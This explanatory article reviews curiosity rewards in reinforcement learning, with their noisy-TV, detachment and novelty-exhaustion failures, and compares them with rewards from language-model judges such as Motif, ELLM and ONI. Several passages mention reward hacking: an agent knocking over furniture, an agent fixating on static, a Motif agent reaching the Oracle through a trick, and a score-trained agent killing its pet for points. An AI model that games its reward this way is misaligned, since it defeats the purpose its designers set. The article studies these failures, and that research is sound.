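# Do language-model judges fix the classic failures of curiosity rewards?

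## How curiosity rewards work, how they fail, and what a language-model judge changes

Curiosity rewards are a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program gets a small bonus, in addition to its task reward, whenever it encounters something new or surprising, which leads it to places it would otherwise rarely reach. Researchers have worked on these bonuses since the early 1990s, and the bonuses have helped programs make progress on video games where earlier methods failed. The bonuses also fail in well-known ways. A program can get stuck in front of a source of random noise, lose track of a promising place, or use up the novelty around it before it has learned its task. Since 2023, several research groups have instead tried rewarding programs for reaching states that a language model judges useful or interesting.

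### Reinforcement learning and sparse rewards

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated house. At each step it observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

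G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the distant ones count. Training usually runs in episodes. A game starts, goes on until death, success or a time limit, and then starts afresh.

The task reward, which the environment gives for reaching the intended goal, is often sparse. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the coffee machine. Until the robot first stumbles on the machine, every attempt scores zero and none looks better than another. Rewarding the robot for each metre it gets closer is not a safe fix, because the direct route may lead to a dead end. It also invites reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, the robot might knock over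 furniture to get through.

Exploring by acting at random works only in small environments, because the number of steps an agent needs grows exponentially with the size of the environment (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020, *Never Give Up*). Ecoffet and colleagues gave a standard algorithm control of a simulated robot arm and rewarded it only for placing an object on the right shelf. It received no reward in a billion frames of training.

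An intrinsic reward fills the silence. The learning system computes it by itself, from its own experience, and adds it to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The constant β sets the weight of the bonus. Researchers typically train the agent on the total reward but measure its success on the task reward alone.

### Counts, prediction errors and random networks

The count bonus shrinks as the number of visits to a state grows:

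bonus(s) = β / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, so the bonus shrinks with each visit. On the hundredth visit it is a tenth of what it was on the first, and on the ten-thousandth it is a hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) credit a bonus of this form to Strehl and Littman (2008), whose method guarantees a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour.

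Plain counting breaks down in large worlds. Two screens of a video game seldom match pixel for pixel, so almost every count stays at zero or one. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that estimates how probable a given screen is in light of the screens so far. If the model gives a screen the probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ after the agent has seen it once more, the pseudo-count is

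N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability the model assigns to a screen rises sharply after one viewing, the screen is probably rare and gets a small pseudo-count, while a screen whose probability hardly changes gets a large one. For instance, a rise from 1/99 to 2/100 gives a pseudo-count of exactly 1. Because the model generalises, similar screens share their counts.

Prediction-error bonuses pay for surprise. The best-known version comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*:

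bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises it, φ̂(s′) is a learned model's prediction of that list from the current state and the chosen action, and η is a scaling constant. The bonus measures the model's error in predicting the result of the agent's own action. Pathak and colleagues trained φ on the side task of guessing, from two successive states, which action the agent had taken between them, so that the summary would keep what the agent can influence and drop things like leaves moving in the wind.

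Random network distillation, or RND, changes the thing to predict. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, the bonus is

bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the agent's current observation, f is a neural network with random weights that never change, and f̂ is a second network that learns to imitate f on the observations the agent has met. The imitation is good on familiar observations and poor on strange ones, so the error measures how unlike the agent's past experience the current observation is. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on fresh images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images rose.

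They chose this odd target because, by their account, a prediction can be wrong for four reasons. The model may have seen too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to get the answer right, or training may fail to find the best fit. Only the first is a sign of novelty. Errors in predicting the next state can come from all four, whereas a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, and a predictor of the same kind can in principle match it.

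### The noisy TV, detachment and novelty exhaustion

The noisy-TV problem is that a curious agent is drawn to endless, unlearnable randomness. In a maze with a television showing static, an agent that earns a bonus for prediction error gets a smaller bonus from the corridors each time, because its model soon learns to predict them. The static stays unpredictable, so the agent maximises its reward by standing still and watching it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this behaviour as a case of reward hacking. A coin toss would have the same effect as the television. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) added a television that the agent controls to a simulated maze. Because the agent's actions affect the picture, the television gets past the filter that Pathak and colleagues had designed.

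Counting visits does not by itself keep noise from distracting an agent. Every frame of static is a state the agent has never visited, so its count starts at zero, and Pathak and colleagues therefore extend the complaint to count-based methods. But according to *BAMDP Shaping*, if the bonus depends on how novel the picture looks, a television that flips among a few preset pictures would stop distracting the agent, while one with an infinite supply of new pictures could distract it forever.

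Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, attribute the failure to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent gathers more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and can't be reduced by more data. A curiosity bonus should reward only epistemic uncertainty, but raw prediction error combines the two. One old proposal is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve, because its predictions of static don't improve. Learning progress has proved hard to measure reliably. Hou and colleagues propose a new way to measure it, but still describe robust exploration near noisy TVs as an open problem.

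Detachment occurs when an agent fails to return to a promising area because it has already collected the bonuses that led there. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which named the problem, gives the example of an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent happens to explore half of the western maze first, then wanders by chance into the eastern maze and explores all of it. The rest of the western maze would still earn it large bonuses, but it has already collected those on the way there, and its neural network has probably forgotten how to cross those rooms while learning the other maze. No bonus now leads the agent back. Ecoffet and colleagues describe intrinsic reward as a "consumable resource", and detachment results from the order in which the agent happens to consume it.

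Novelty exhaustion occurs when a novelty bonus fades to almost nothing before the agent has learned what it needs. Suppose a room contains a locked door, and the key lies several rooms away. The agent may pass the door thousands of times before it first arrives with the key, and by then it earns almost no bonus for visiting the room or anything on the way there. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues make the general point that once a state's novelty has vanished, the agent has no encouragement to return, whatever it could still learn from there. The agent then wanders without direction, unless the designers have matched the speed at which the bonus fades to the speed at which the agent learns. Burda and colleagues saw a related effect in 2018 when they trained agents on the RND bonus alone. The agents earned their best game scores by interacting with certain objects, but once those interactions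 became repetitive, the bonus gave no incentive to continue, and scores were not consistently high.

### Fading within an episode and fading over training

Detachment and exhaustion both depend on a bonus that stays used up, and not every bonus does. A designer can count visits over the whole of training, or only within the current episode, resetting the count when the episode ends. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Stanton and Clune with first distinguishing the two. With an episodic count, the first visit of an episode to a room earns the agent the same bonus whether it has entered that room in thousands of earlier episodes or has never seen it.

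Neither choice is best in every environment. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two on small dungeon maps where the agent earns a task reward only for reaching its goal. The whole-training bonus was 1/√N. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 after that. The table gives the average reward over five runs. A score near 1 means the agent reliably reaches the goal.

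| Task | Number of different maps | What the bonus counts | Whole-training bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with lava walls | 1 | positions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Rooms with lava walls | 3 | positions | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Rooms with lava walls | 10 | positions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Rooms with lava walls | unlimited | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors with dead ends | 1 | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 |
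| Rooms with lava walls | unlimited | game messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Key and locked door | unlimited | game messages | 0.97 | 0.89 |

When the map changes every episode, the whole-training count wrongly treats the top left corner of a new map as already visited if the agent has been to the top left corner of an old one. The corridor task shows that an episodic bonus has the opposite weakness. The map has M corridors, each just long enough to fill an episode, and a reward at the end of one of them. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so the agent may settle on any of them, with a 1 in M chance that it is the right one. A whole-training bonus shrinks as the agent revisits the first corridor, which pushes it on to the next.

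The rows with game messages are the most relevant to language models. On the task where a bonus that counted positions over the whole of training scored zero, one that counted the game's text messages over the same period scored 0.99. Unlike a pair of coordinates, a message such as "It's a wall" means the same thing on every map. So whether a bonus works depends on what it counts as well as on when the count resets.

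Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of fading together. Their agent earns an episodic bonus times a factor from RND, which lies between 1 and 5 and falls towards 1 as a state grows familiar over training. The product falls but never reaches zero, so the bonus does not run out. However, it also keeps influencing the agent's behaviour, so they had to train a separate policy that follows only the task reward. Resetting the count doesn't solve the problem of static on a screen either, if each frame still registers as a new state within the episode.

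### How a judge turns opinion into reward

None of these bonuses depends on what a state is good for. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) observe in *Motif* that an agent that finds its first key doesn't know that keys open doors, whereas a person would pick it up because they know what keys are for. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about keys and doors, so some systems use one as a judge and turn its assessment of a state into the intrinsic reward. The typical pipeline has four steps.

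**Describing the state.** A judge that reads text needs a caption, a short description of what the agent sees or what has just happened. Some games supply captions. NetHack prints a message on roughly 10 to 20 percent of its screens, for example when a monster dies or the agent bumps into a wall, and Klissarov and colleagues used these messages unchanged. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) notes that a captioning model could write the captions where the environment offers no text.

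**Judging the description.** The judge can label each caption as helpful or unhelpful for the task, or it can compare two captions and name the better one, or neither. Klissarov and colleagues chose comparison. They prompted the language model to summarise its knowledge of the game and analyse both captions before giving its preference. Labelling captions one at a time is simpler but coarser, because a few gold pieces and a rare treasure both count as "helpful" and earn the same reward.

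**Distilling the judgments.** Asking the judge about every state would take far too long. The system that Zheng and colleagues built plays about 30,000 steps of NetHack per second. Over a run of two billion steps its language model labelled some 810,000 captions, about 0.04 percent of the total. So most designs train a small, fast network, the distilled reward model, to imitate the judge. For pairwise preferences the usual formula is

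P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores that the network gives to the two states. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judge's recorded choices. A lead of one point for state a corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the judge prefers it. With single labels, the network can instead learn to predict the label, or the system can simply look captions up in a table of past verdicts and pay nothing for a caption that is not there yet.

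**Training the agent.** The distilled model then rewards the agent at every step, alone or together with the task reward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it. Designers often process the scores first. For example, Klissarov and colleagues set low scores to zero to suppress noise from mistaken judgments, then divided the remaining scores by a power of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode.

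Designs differ in when the judging happens. Klissarov and colleagues did all of it before training, on game screens collected from an agent that had learned to maximise the game's score, and then left the reward model unchanged. Zheng and colleagues object that such a collection may not exist for a new environment, and that gathering a varied one often requires a workable reward already. Their system sends the agent's own captions to the judge during training and updates the reward model as the verdicts arrive. Other systems combine the first two steps by using a vision-language model as the judge. It accepts images as well as text, so these systems show it the screen or camera picture directly.

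The largest change from a count or a prediction error is that the reward no longer depends on the agent's history. A fixed distilled reward model gives the same reward for the thousandth sight of a staircase as for the first. To make the reward fade, designers have to add a count, and they then face the same choice between resetting it each episode and keeping it for all of training.

### The games that serve as test worlds

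**NetHack** is a dungeon game from 1987 that runs in a text terminal. Each game generates a new set of more than 50 levels, and the player must descend through them, fetch an amulet and escape with it. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of turns. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a research platform with smaller goals, such as finding the stairs or a character known as the Oracle. According to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, NetHack is hard for agents that learn from scratch because rewards are sparse, games are very long, chance plays a large part, and it is difficult to work out which past action earned a reward.

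*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduced **MiniHack**, a kit for building small tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules. Researchers use it to isolate one difficulty, such as crossing a river by pushing boulders into it. The lava rooms and corridors that Henaff and colleagues used are MiniHack tasks.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced **Crafter**, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft and designed for research. The player gathers food and materials in a new random world each episode and can unlock 22 achievements, each of which earns 1 point the first time it occurs in an episode. Many achievements depend on others. Collecting a diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The standard agent sees only small colour images, so a judge that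 reads text needs a captioner, a program or model that puts what the agent sees into words.

**Montezuma's Revenge** is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Even with perfect play, rewards are hundreds of steps apart. It was the standard test for novelty bonuses in the 2010s. In 2018, the best RND agent of Burda and colleagues often found 22 of the 24 rooms. By 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues had passed the human world record with Go-Explore, a method that stores visited places and returns to them. The game has the same layout in every episode, unlike the other three games, so it suits a bonus that fades over the whole of training.

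## The case that judging meaning avoids the old failures

Count bonuses and prediction-error bonuses both measure how unfamiliar a state is. Researchers who replace them with a language-model judge argue that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to measure, because most of what is new in a large world is useless. Even an agent that avoids the noisy-TV problem can spend most of its training time on useless novelties.

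### Most novelty is useless

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, extend the old complaint about the noisy TV to agents that measure novelty on text descriptions instead of pixels, so that two pictures of the same scene count as one. Such an agent could still spend all its time trying every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. Each arrangement would have a new description, but hardly any would matter to a person. Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *Exploring Beyond Curiosity Rewards*, similarly argue that an agent without prior knowledge needs more experience than it should, because most of the novelty it finds has little to do with the task.

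People explore an unfamiliar video game differently. They assume that ladders are for climbing and that a snake is probably an enemy, so they try the plausibly useful things first. Du and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which players explored far worse when the game no longer had such cues. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared people and curious agents in Crafter. Adults who played for up to 20 minutes scored higher on average than agents driven by two standard curiosity rewards, on all five measures of exploration. This result supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because adults bring much more to a game than a sense of what is worth trying.

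Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in *SENSEI*: an agent can't know that something is interesting until it has tried it and seen interesting consequences. A robot at a desk could explore by sweeping its arm everywhere it can reach, or by hitting the desk at various speeds, whereas a person would try the drawer and the objects. Children get past the problem partly by copying the adults around them, and Sancaktar and colleagues propose that a language model can fill the role of those adults. People wrote most of its training text, so its answers are likely to reflect what people find interesting.

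The language model doesn't have to be able to play the game. Klissarov and colleagues built their system, Motif, on the principle that evaluating is often easier than generating. The judge only has to recognise that opening a door is better than walking into it, and the agent learns which buttons to press through reinforcement learning. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this approach on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. They compared GPT-4o choosing actions itself with an agent trained on rewards derived from smaller open models' comparisons of observations. GPT-4o matched the trained agent only on the web tasks. The researchers also asked a language model which of two observations would follow a given action, and which of two actions had led to a given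 observation. It did relatively poorly on both questions, so a model can be a useful judge even when it has a poor grasp of how actions change the environment.

### Suggesting goals and paying for matches

ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), a system by Du and colleagues, uses a language model to propose goals and rewards the agent for reaching them. In the game Crafter, a captioner reads the internal data and fills in a template with the objects in view, the items the agent carries and any trouble it is in, such as hunger. The system adds a list of available verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" Codex, a 2021 language model from OpenAI, generates a short list of goals, such as chopping a tree or attacking a skeleton. The agent then takes a step, and a second captioner uses a verb and a noun to describe what it did, such as "eat cow".

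To decide whether the event matches a goal, a small language model called SentenceBERT turns each text into a list of numbers, E, and the system computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

Here c is the caption of the event and g is a goal. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the texts diverge in meaning. The agent earns

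reward = the highest similarity to any current goal, if it exceeds a threshold T; otherwise 0

The threshold stops the agent from collecting small rewards for events that only loosely resemble a goal. ELLM also drops any goal that the agent has already reached in the current episode.

Du and colleagues changed Crafter so that common sense would matter more. The original game has a single "do" action, which attacks a zombie, eats a plant or drinks water depending on what the agent faces. They replaced it with verb-noun combinations, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones, such as trying to drink a furnace. They also made fights and table-building easier, and report that the methods ranked in the same order without this help. No agent received a task reward during this phase. The table gives the average number of different achievements per episode over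 five runs.

| What earns the agent a reward | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|
| Sensible goals from a hand-written list, checked exactly | about 9 |
| Goals suggested by the language model (ELLM) | about 6 |
| Any verb-noun goal, sensible or not, once per episode | under 3 |
| States far from other states in memory | under 3 |
| RND bonus | under 3 |

Six of the game's 22 achievements is still a modest total, although *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes chains of prerequisites up to eight levels deep. The first and third rows are the best evidence for the common-sense view. Both agents earned rewards that hand-written code computed exactly, and both earned each reward once per episode. The only difference was that the agent in the third row was also rewarded for nonsense, which reduced its achievements by more than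 two thirds. The size of the gap depends on how much nonsense the designers made available.

The language model's contribution is harder to isolate. The worked examples in the prompt already contained six of the ten sensible actions that later earned the agent rewards. Du and colleagues therefore tried a prompt with general instructions and only two example goals. The share of good suggestions fell from 65 to 34 percent, yet the agent's performance held up. Bad suggestions do limited damage when the agent can't carry them out, because it earns no reward for them. But about a third of the rewards in the main experiment went to senseless actions such as mining grass, because the system counted an attempt in front of the right object as a success. Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone.

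A second test used Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a room by moving five misplaced objects. The language model judged whether each object belonged in each place, answering yes or no. In three of four rooms, ELLM put more objects where people had said they should go than the curiosity methods did. Its success was much higher in the first two rooms, where the model recognised 86 and 88 percent of the correct placements, than in the other two, where it recognised 50 and 67 percent. The benefit seems to depend on how well the model can judge where the particular objects belong.

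### Comparing events and learning a reward from the comparisons

ELLM queries a language model about every observation, which Zheng and colleagues consider infeasible for agents that train on billions of steps. Motif makes all its queries beforehand. Klissarov and colleagues trained a NetHack agent on the game's score for a billion steps, saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, and repeated this ten times. They drew 500,000 pairs from the resulting roughly ten million screens. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, compared the two game messages in each pair. The standard prompt instructed the model to prefer play that raises the score, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. It gave a usable answer about 90 percent of the time.

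A network then learned a score for each message by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the verdicts. For a single pair the loss is

−log P(a preferred to b), if the judge chose a

−½ log P(a preferred to b) − ½ log P(b preferred to a), if the judge chose neither

P is the probability that the network's scores imply under the earlier formula for pairwise preferences. Suppose the judge chose a. If the network gives both messages the same score, P is one half and the loss is 0.69. Scoring a one point above b cuts the loss to 0.31, and scoring it one point below raises the loss to 1.31. If the judge chose neither, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, and a one-point gap in either direction raises it from 0.69 to 0.81. Training thus separates the scores of messages that the judge distinguishes and keeps the other scores close together.

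The finished reward model reads only the message, letter by letter, while the agent it rewards sees the whole game. Klissarov and colleagues processed the model's scores as described earlier, setting the lower half to zero, and trained agents on the resulting rewards, both with and without the task reward.

Agents trained on the judge's reward alone reached a higher NetHack score, averaged over ten runs, than agents trained on the score itself. Agents that received both rewards did better still, while novelty bonuses added little. Klissarov and colleagues know of no earlier case in which an intrinsic reward alone outperformed the game's own reward on a complex task where that reward is fairly frequent.

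Part of the explanation is that NetHack's score is a poor training signal. An agent trained on it hurries downstairs, where new levels bring points and gold, and meets monsters it is too weak to fight. The agent trained on the judge's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The score-trained agent also killed the player's pet, which earns points, in 99 percent of games, compared with 33 percent for the judge-trained agent, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

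The staircase tasks compare Motif with a novelty bonus more directly. The agent earns a task reward only when it reaches a certain dungeon level. For the second level, Motif learned faster than RND, but RND ended with the higher success rate. For the third and fourth levels, Klissarov and colleagues report no successes for RND or for the task reward alone, while Motif made substantial progress even without the task reward. In an appendix, they add that some novelty methods made progress on the fourth level when combined with the task reward, so the report of no successes may overstate the gap, although none of these methods came close to Motif overall. A novelty bonus was enough to reach a goal one staircase away, but the judge had an advantage when the goal was further off. On the hardest task, finding the Oracle, Motif's success rate of about 30 percent came largely from a trick that *AI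 Finds A Way* (2026) retells as a case of reward hacking.

Motif's results depend on how the judge evaluates the game's messages, not only on the messages themselves. Counting messages had been enough on small MiniHack maps, but when Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value of 1, the resulting agents were not competitive with Motif. The quality of the judge mattered too, as success on the third-level task rose when they moved from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. When they removed every hint about good play from the prompt, the judge's reward still produced good scores, though lower ones, so Llama 2 could identify good play in NetHack without being told what it was.

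### Paying for the door as well as the room behind it

Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of this success to anticipatory reward, which the agent receives as soon as an event makes later progress likely. Their reward model gave some of its highest scores to messages about opening a door, finding a hidden passage and pushing a boulder aside, though none of these is worth much in itself. The game shows the message "In what direction?" when a player tries a door. When they prompted the judge to favor only gold, this message rose sharply in the ranking, presumably because there may be gold on the other side. Thomaz and colleagues had described the same habit in 2006 in people who trained learning programs by hand.

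A novelty bonus rewards the agent for opening a door only while the door itself is new. After that, the agent has to learn from experience that doors lead to new rooms, and the learning algorithm has to pass credit for each discovery back through all the steps before it, which is the credit assignment problem. If a discovery is worth 1 and comes 200 steps after the door opens, a discount γ of 0.99 reduces its value at the door to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and the agent needs many trips to learn even that. With an anticipatory reward, the agent receives the reward at the door on the first trip.

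The ideal version of such a reward is a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from a state onwards. An agent with a perfect value function would only need to look one step ahead. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues compared rewards learned from a judge's preferences with the value functions of agents at various stages of training, in three domains. The learned rewards matched the value functions more closely as the agents became more skilled, and matched them better than the task reward did. In Wordle, they almost exactly matched the value function of a near-perfect player. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the learned reward singled out picking up the key and opening the door, and an agent trained on it succeeded reliably in a fraction of the time needed with the goal reward alone. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research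 on agents that plan in units larger than single actions, interprets such rewards as a form of reward redistribution, an established way of making credit assignment easier.

The foresight can be shallow, however. Klissarov and colleagues published one of Llama 2's comparisons as a clear example of anticipation. The model chose a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet over one about solid stone. Its stated reason was that the staircase might allow the player to descend deeper, even though a staircase up leads the other way. The helmet makes the choice defensible, but the reason looks more like an association between staircases and progress than an understanding of where this one leads.

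### Judging while the agent learns

Zheng and colleagues designed ONI (2024, revised in 2025) to work without Motif's ready-made collection of messages. Gathering that collection took a billion extra steps of training on the game's score, even when the task was a different one. In ONI, new captions from the agent's own games go into a queue, and a language model on a separate machine processes them, newest first, while the agent keeps playing.

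ONI has three variants. ONI-retrieval uses the table of past verdicts mentioned earlier and gives a reward of 1 for each caption marked helpful. ONI-classification trains a network on the same verdicts, so it can also reward captions the judge has never read. It gives a reward of 1 when the network's estimated probability of "helpful" is above one half. ONI-ranking uses pairwise comparisons, as Motif does. All three reduce the reward for a caption that recurs within an episode.

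Zheng and colleagues trained each agent five times, for two billion steps each time. ONI-classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Agents with only the task reward failed at everything except the score task. Without any task reward, ONI-classification beat Motif on three of the four measures of progress (experience, depth, gold and number of places explored). The ready-made collection that Motif used was evidently not essential.

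ONI-retrieval, which is little more than a list of approved messages, performed nearly as well as ONI-classification, and the finer judgments of ONI-ranking brought no clear gain. Zheng and colleagues say this is probably because all these tasks take place early in NetHack, where the same few messages keep coming up. ONI-classification's learned model helped when labels were scarce. With only one in a hundred of the judge's labels, it performed about as well as before, while ONI-retrieval's performance dropped sharply.

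Another comparison fits the common-sense view less well. Zheng and colleagues built a simplified version of ELLM that adds up ready-made lists of numbers for the words in a message and rewards the agent according to their similarity to one sentence about good play. It uses no language model as a judge and ignores word order. On the main tasks, this method came close to or matched Motif and ONI, but it failed with subtler instructions. Told to collect gold but not kill monsters, or the reverse, it produced two agents that behaved almost identically, whereas ONI-retrieval produced a gold collector and a fighter. Klissarov and colleagues also found in 2024 that, of four ways to get a reward from a language model, similarity to a description of the goal gave the worst results. In the early levels of NetHack, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising promising words, while more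 complicated aims need a judge that understands sentences.

Zheng and colleagues did not test novelty bonuses themselves. They relied on the earlier finding that these didn't help on the same tasks, so ONI is evidence about how to judge but adds little on whether judging beats novelty. It does suggest that a small model can now be a capable judge. Using Motif's method, they found no significant difference between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, although size had made a clear difference with Llama 2 a year earlier.

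### Newer judges and other worlds

Later systems need less information from the game. Sancaktar and colleagues used no captions. They had GPT-4 pick the more interesting image from each pair, then trained a reward model on its choices, as in Motif. They collected the images with Plan2Explore, a curiosity method that trains several models to predict what comes next and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. This disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty.

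In two MiniHack tasks, the agent must fetch a key to open a door or a chest. Over ten runs, their agent picked up the key, reached the lock and solved the task more often than Plan2Explore, although neither received the task reward. A further agent that started with what theirs had learned about the world needed roughly a hundredth of the experience to learn the key-and-door task that a standard algorithm needed from scratch. On a simulated desk with a drawer, buttons and blocks, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm and RND mostly moved it around the middle of the picture, while their agent handled most of the objects more often than either. It did about equally well when GPT-4 wrote the description of the desk itself.

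These results support the claim that human-like interests direct an agent towards useful objects. They give weaker support for replacing curiosity altogether, because Sancaktar and colleagues kept an uncertainty bonus alongside the judge's reward, and their agent solved the MiniHack tasks less often without the bonus.

Bougie and Watanabe use a language model differently, to generate actions and compress the agent's history. They map the agent's experience directly into the model's internal vocabulary, so the game needs no captions. They report that their agents needed less experience to learn than agents using earlier curiosity methods on Crafter, MiniHack, Atari games and a text-based grid world. *MaestroMotif* (2024) extends Motif's method by using the judge to create a separate reward for each NetHack skill. Its judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave a usable answer about 98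 percent of the time.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) found a limit when it used Motif as a comparison method in a setting where agents have no given task and set their own goals. The reward model predicted the language model's preferences on new pairs with 50.2 percent accuracy, no better than chance, so the reward taught the agent nothing. The paper's explanation is that Motif works where a judge can recognise good behaviour without knowing the goal, from signs such as lost health or gained resources. Without such signs, the judge needs some idea of the goal to tell what is useful.

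### What the view predicts for the noisy TV, detachment and exhaustion

A judge's reward doesn't depend on surprise, so if the judge rates the static on a noisy TV as worthless at first, that rating should not change however long the agent watches. Adding a source of randomness to a world should therefore slow a judge-rewarded agent much less than a curious one. Du and colleagues use the noisy TV to motivate their method, but their main experiments don't include one.

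Detachment should not arise either, because a fixed reward model rewards the same events again in every episode. In the example of the two mazes, after its long detour through the eastern maze, the agent would get as much reward as before for the doors and passages on the way to the unexplored half of the western maze. Its network might have forgotten how to cross those rooms, but the agent would have a reason to relearn the way. If the view is right, agents with a judge should keep returning to promising places without a separate memory of where those places are.

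The same property should prevent novelty exhaustion. An agent that has passed a locked door thousands of times would still earn the full reward for picking up the key and for opening the door, however long it took to learn the connection between them. The safeguards against repetition in ELLM, Motif and ONI don't change this prediction, because they reset every episode. A judge's reward should therefore last as long as the agent needs it, provided the judge rewards the steps that lead to the goal.

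## The rival views: the failures move elsewhere, or judgment and novelty must be combined

Two other views conflict with these predictions. The displacement view is that a judge only moves the old failures into the caption, the judge's errors and the limits of its taste. The combination view is that an agent needs both a judge and a novelty measure, because each corrects the other's faults.

### Splitting the reward into parts

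The dispute is easier to follow with the reward written as a product:

reward = J(c(o)) × h(history)

Here o is the agent's observation, c turns it into a caption, J is the judge's score for that caption, and h is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the caption repeats. The formula is a tool for analysis, not a published theorem, but most of the rewards described so far fit it.

A count bonus sets J to 1, which values every caption equally, so only rarity affects the reward. A pure judge sets h to 1, so the reward depends on the caption's content and not on how often the agent has encountered it. ELLM and Motif lie between these two. In the table, N is the number of times a caption has occurred, and β sets how fast Motif's reward falls as N grows.

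| Reward | Caption c(o) | Judgment J | Discount h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | position, picture or game message | 1 | 1/√N, over all of training |
| Pure judge | text or picture | the judge's score | 1 |
| ELLM | description of the event | similarity to a suggested goal, or 0 below a threshold | 1 until the agent reaches the goal, then 0 for the rest of the episode |
| Motif | game message | learned score, or 0 below a cutoff | 1/N^β, within the episode |

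Even a reward that uses no words needs some version of c. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out that when a world has more states than an agent can ever visit, a visit count depends entirely on how the designers group similar states.

How c groups observations largely determines the effect of noise. If c passes each raw picture from a noisy TV through unchanged, h stays at 1 and the count bonus never shrinks. If c turns every picture into "a television showing static", the count bonus falls to a tenth by the hundredth step. A good caption can therefore protect an agent from static without a judge. A pure judge protects it only if static scores exactly zero, because small rewards add up. With a discount γ of 0.99, a reward of 0.01 at every step totals 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as an immediate event with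 a score of 1.

A television that shows scenes from films is harder to deal with, because a captioner might report doors opening and treasure being discovered. If each caption is new, h doesn't shrink. If the judge scores one caption in twenty as 1 and the rest as 0, the agent receives an average of 0.05 per step, and watching forever is worth 5. With a count bonus on the same captions, watching forever would be worth 100. The judge greatly reduces the reward for watching but doesn't eliminate it.

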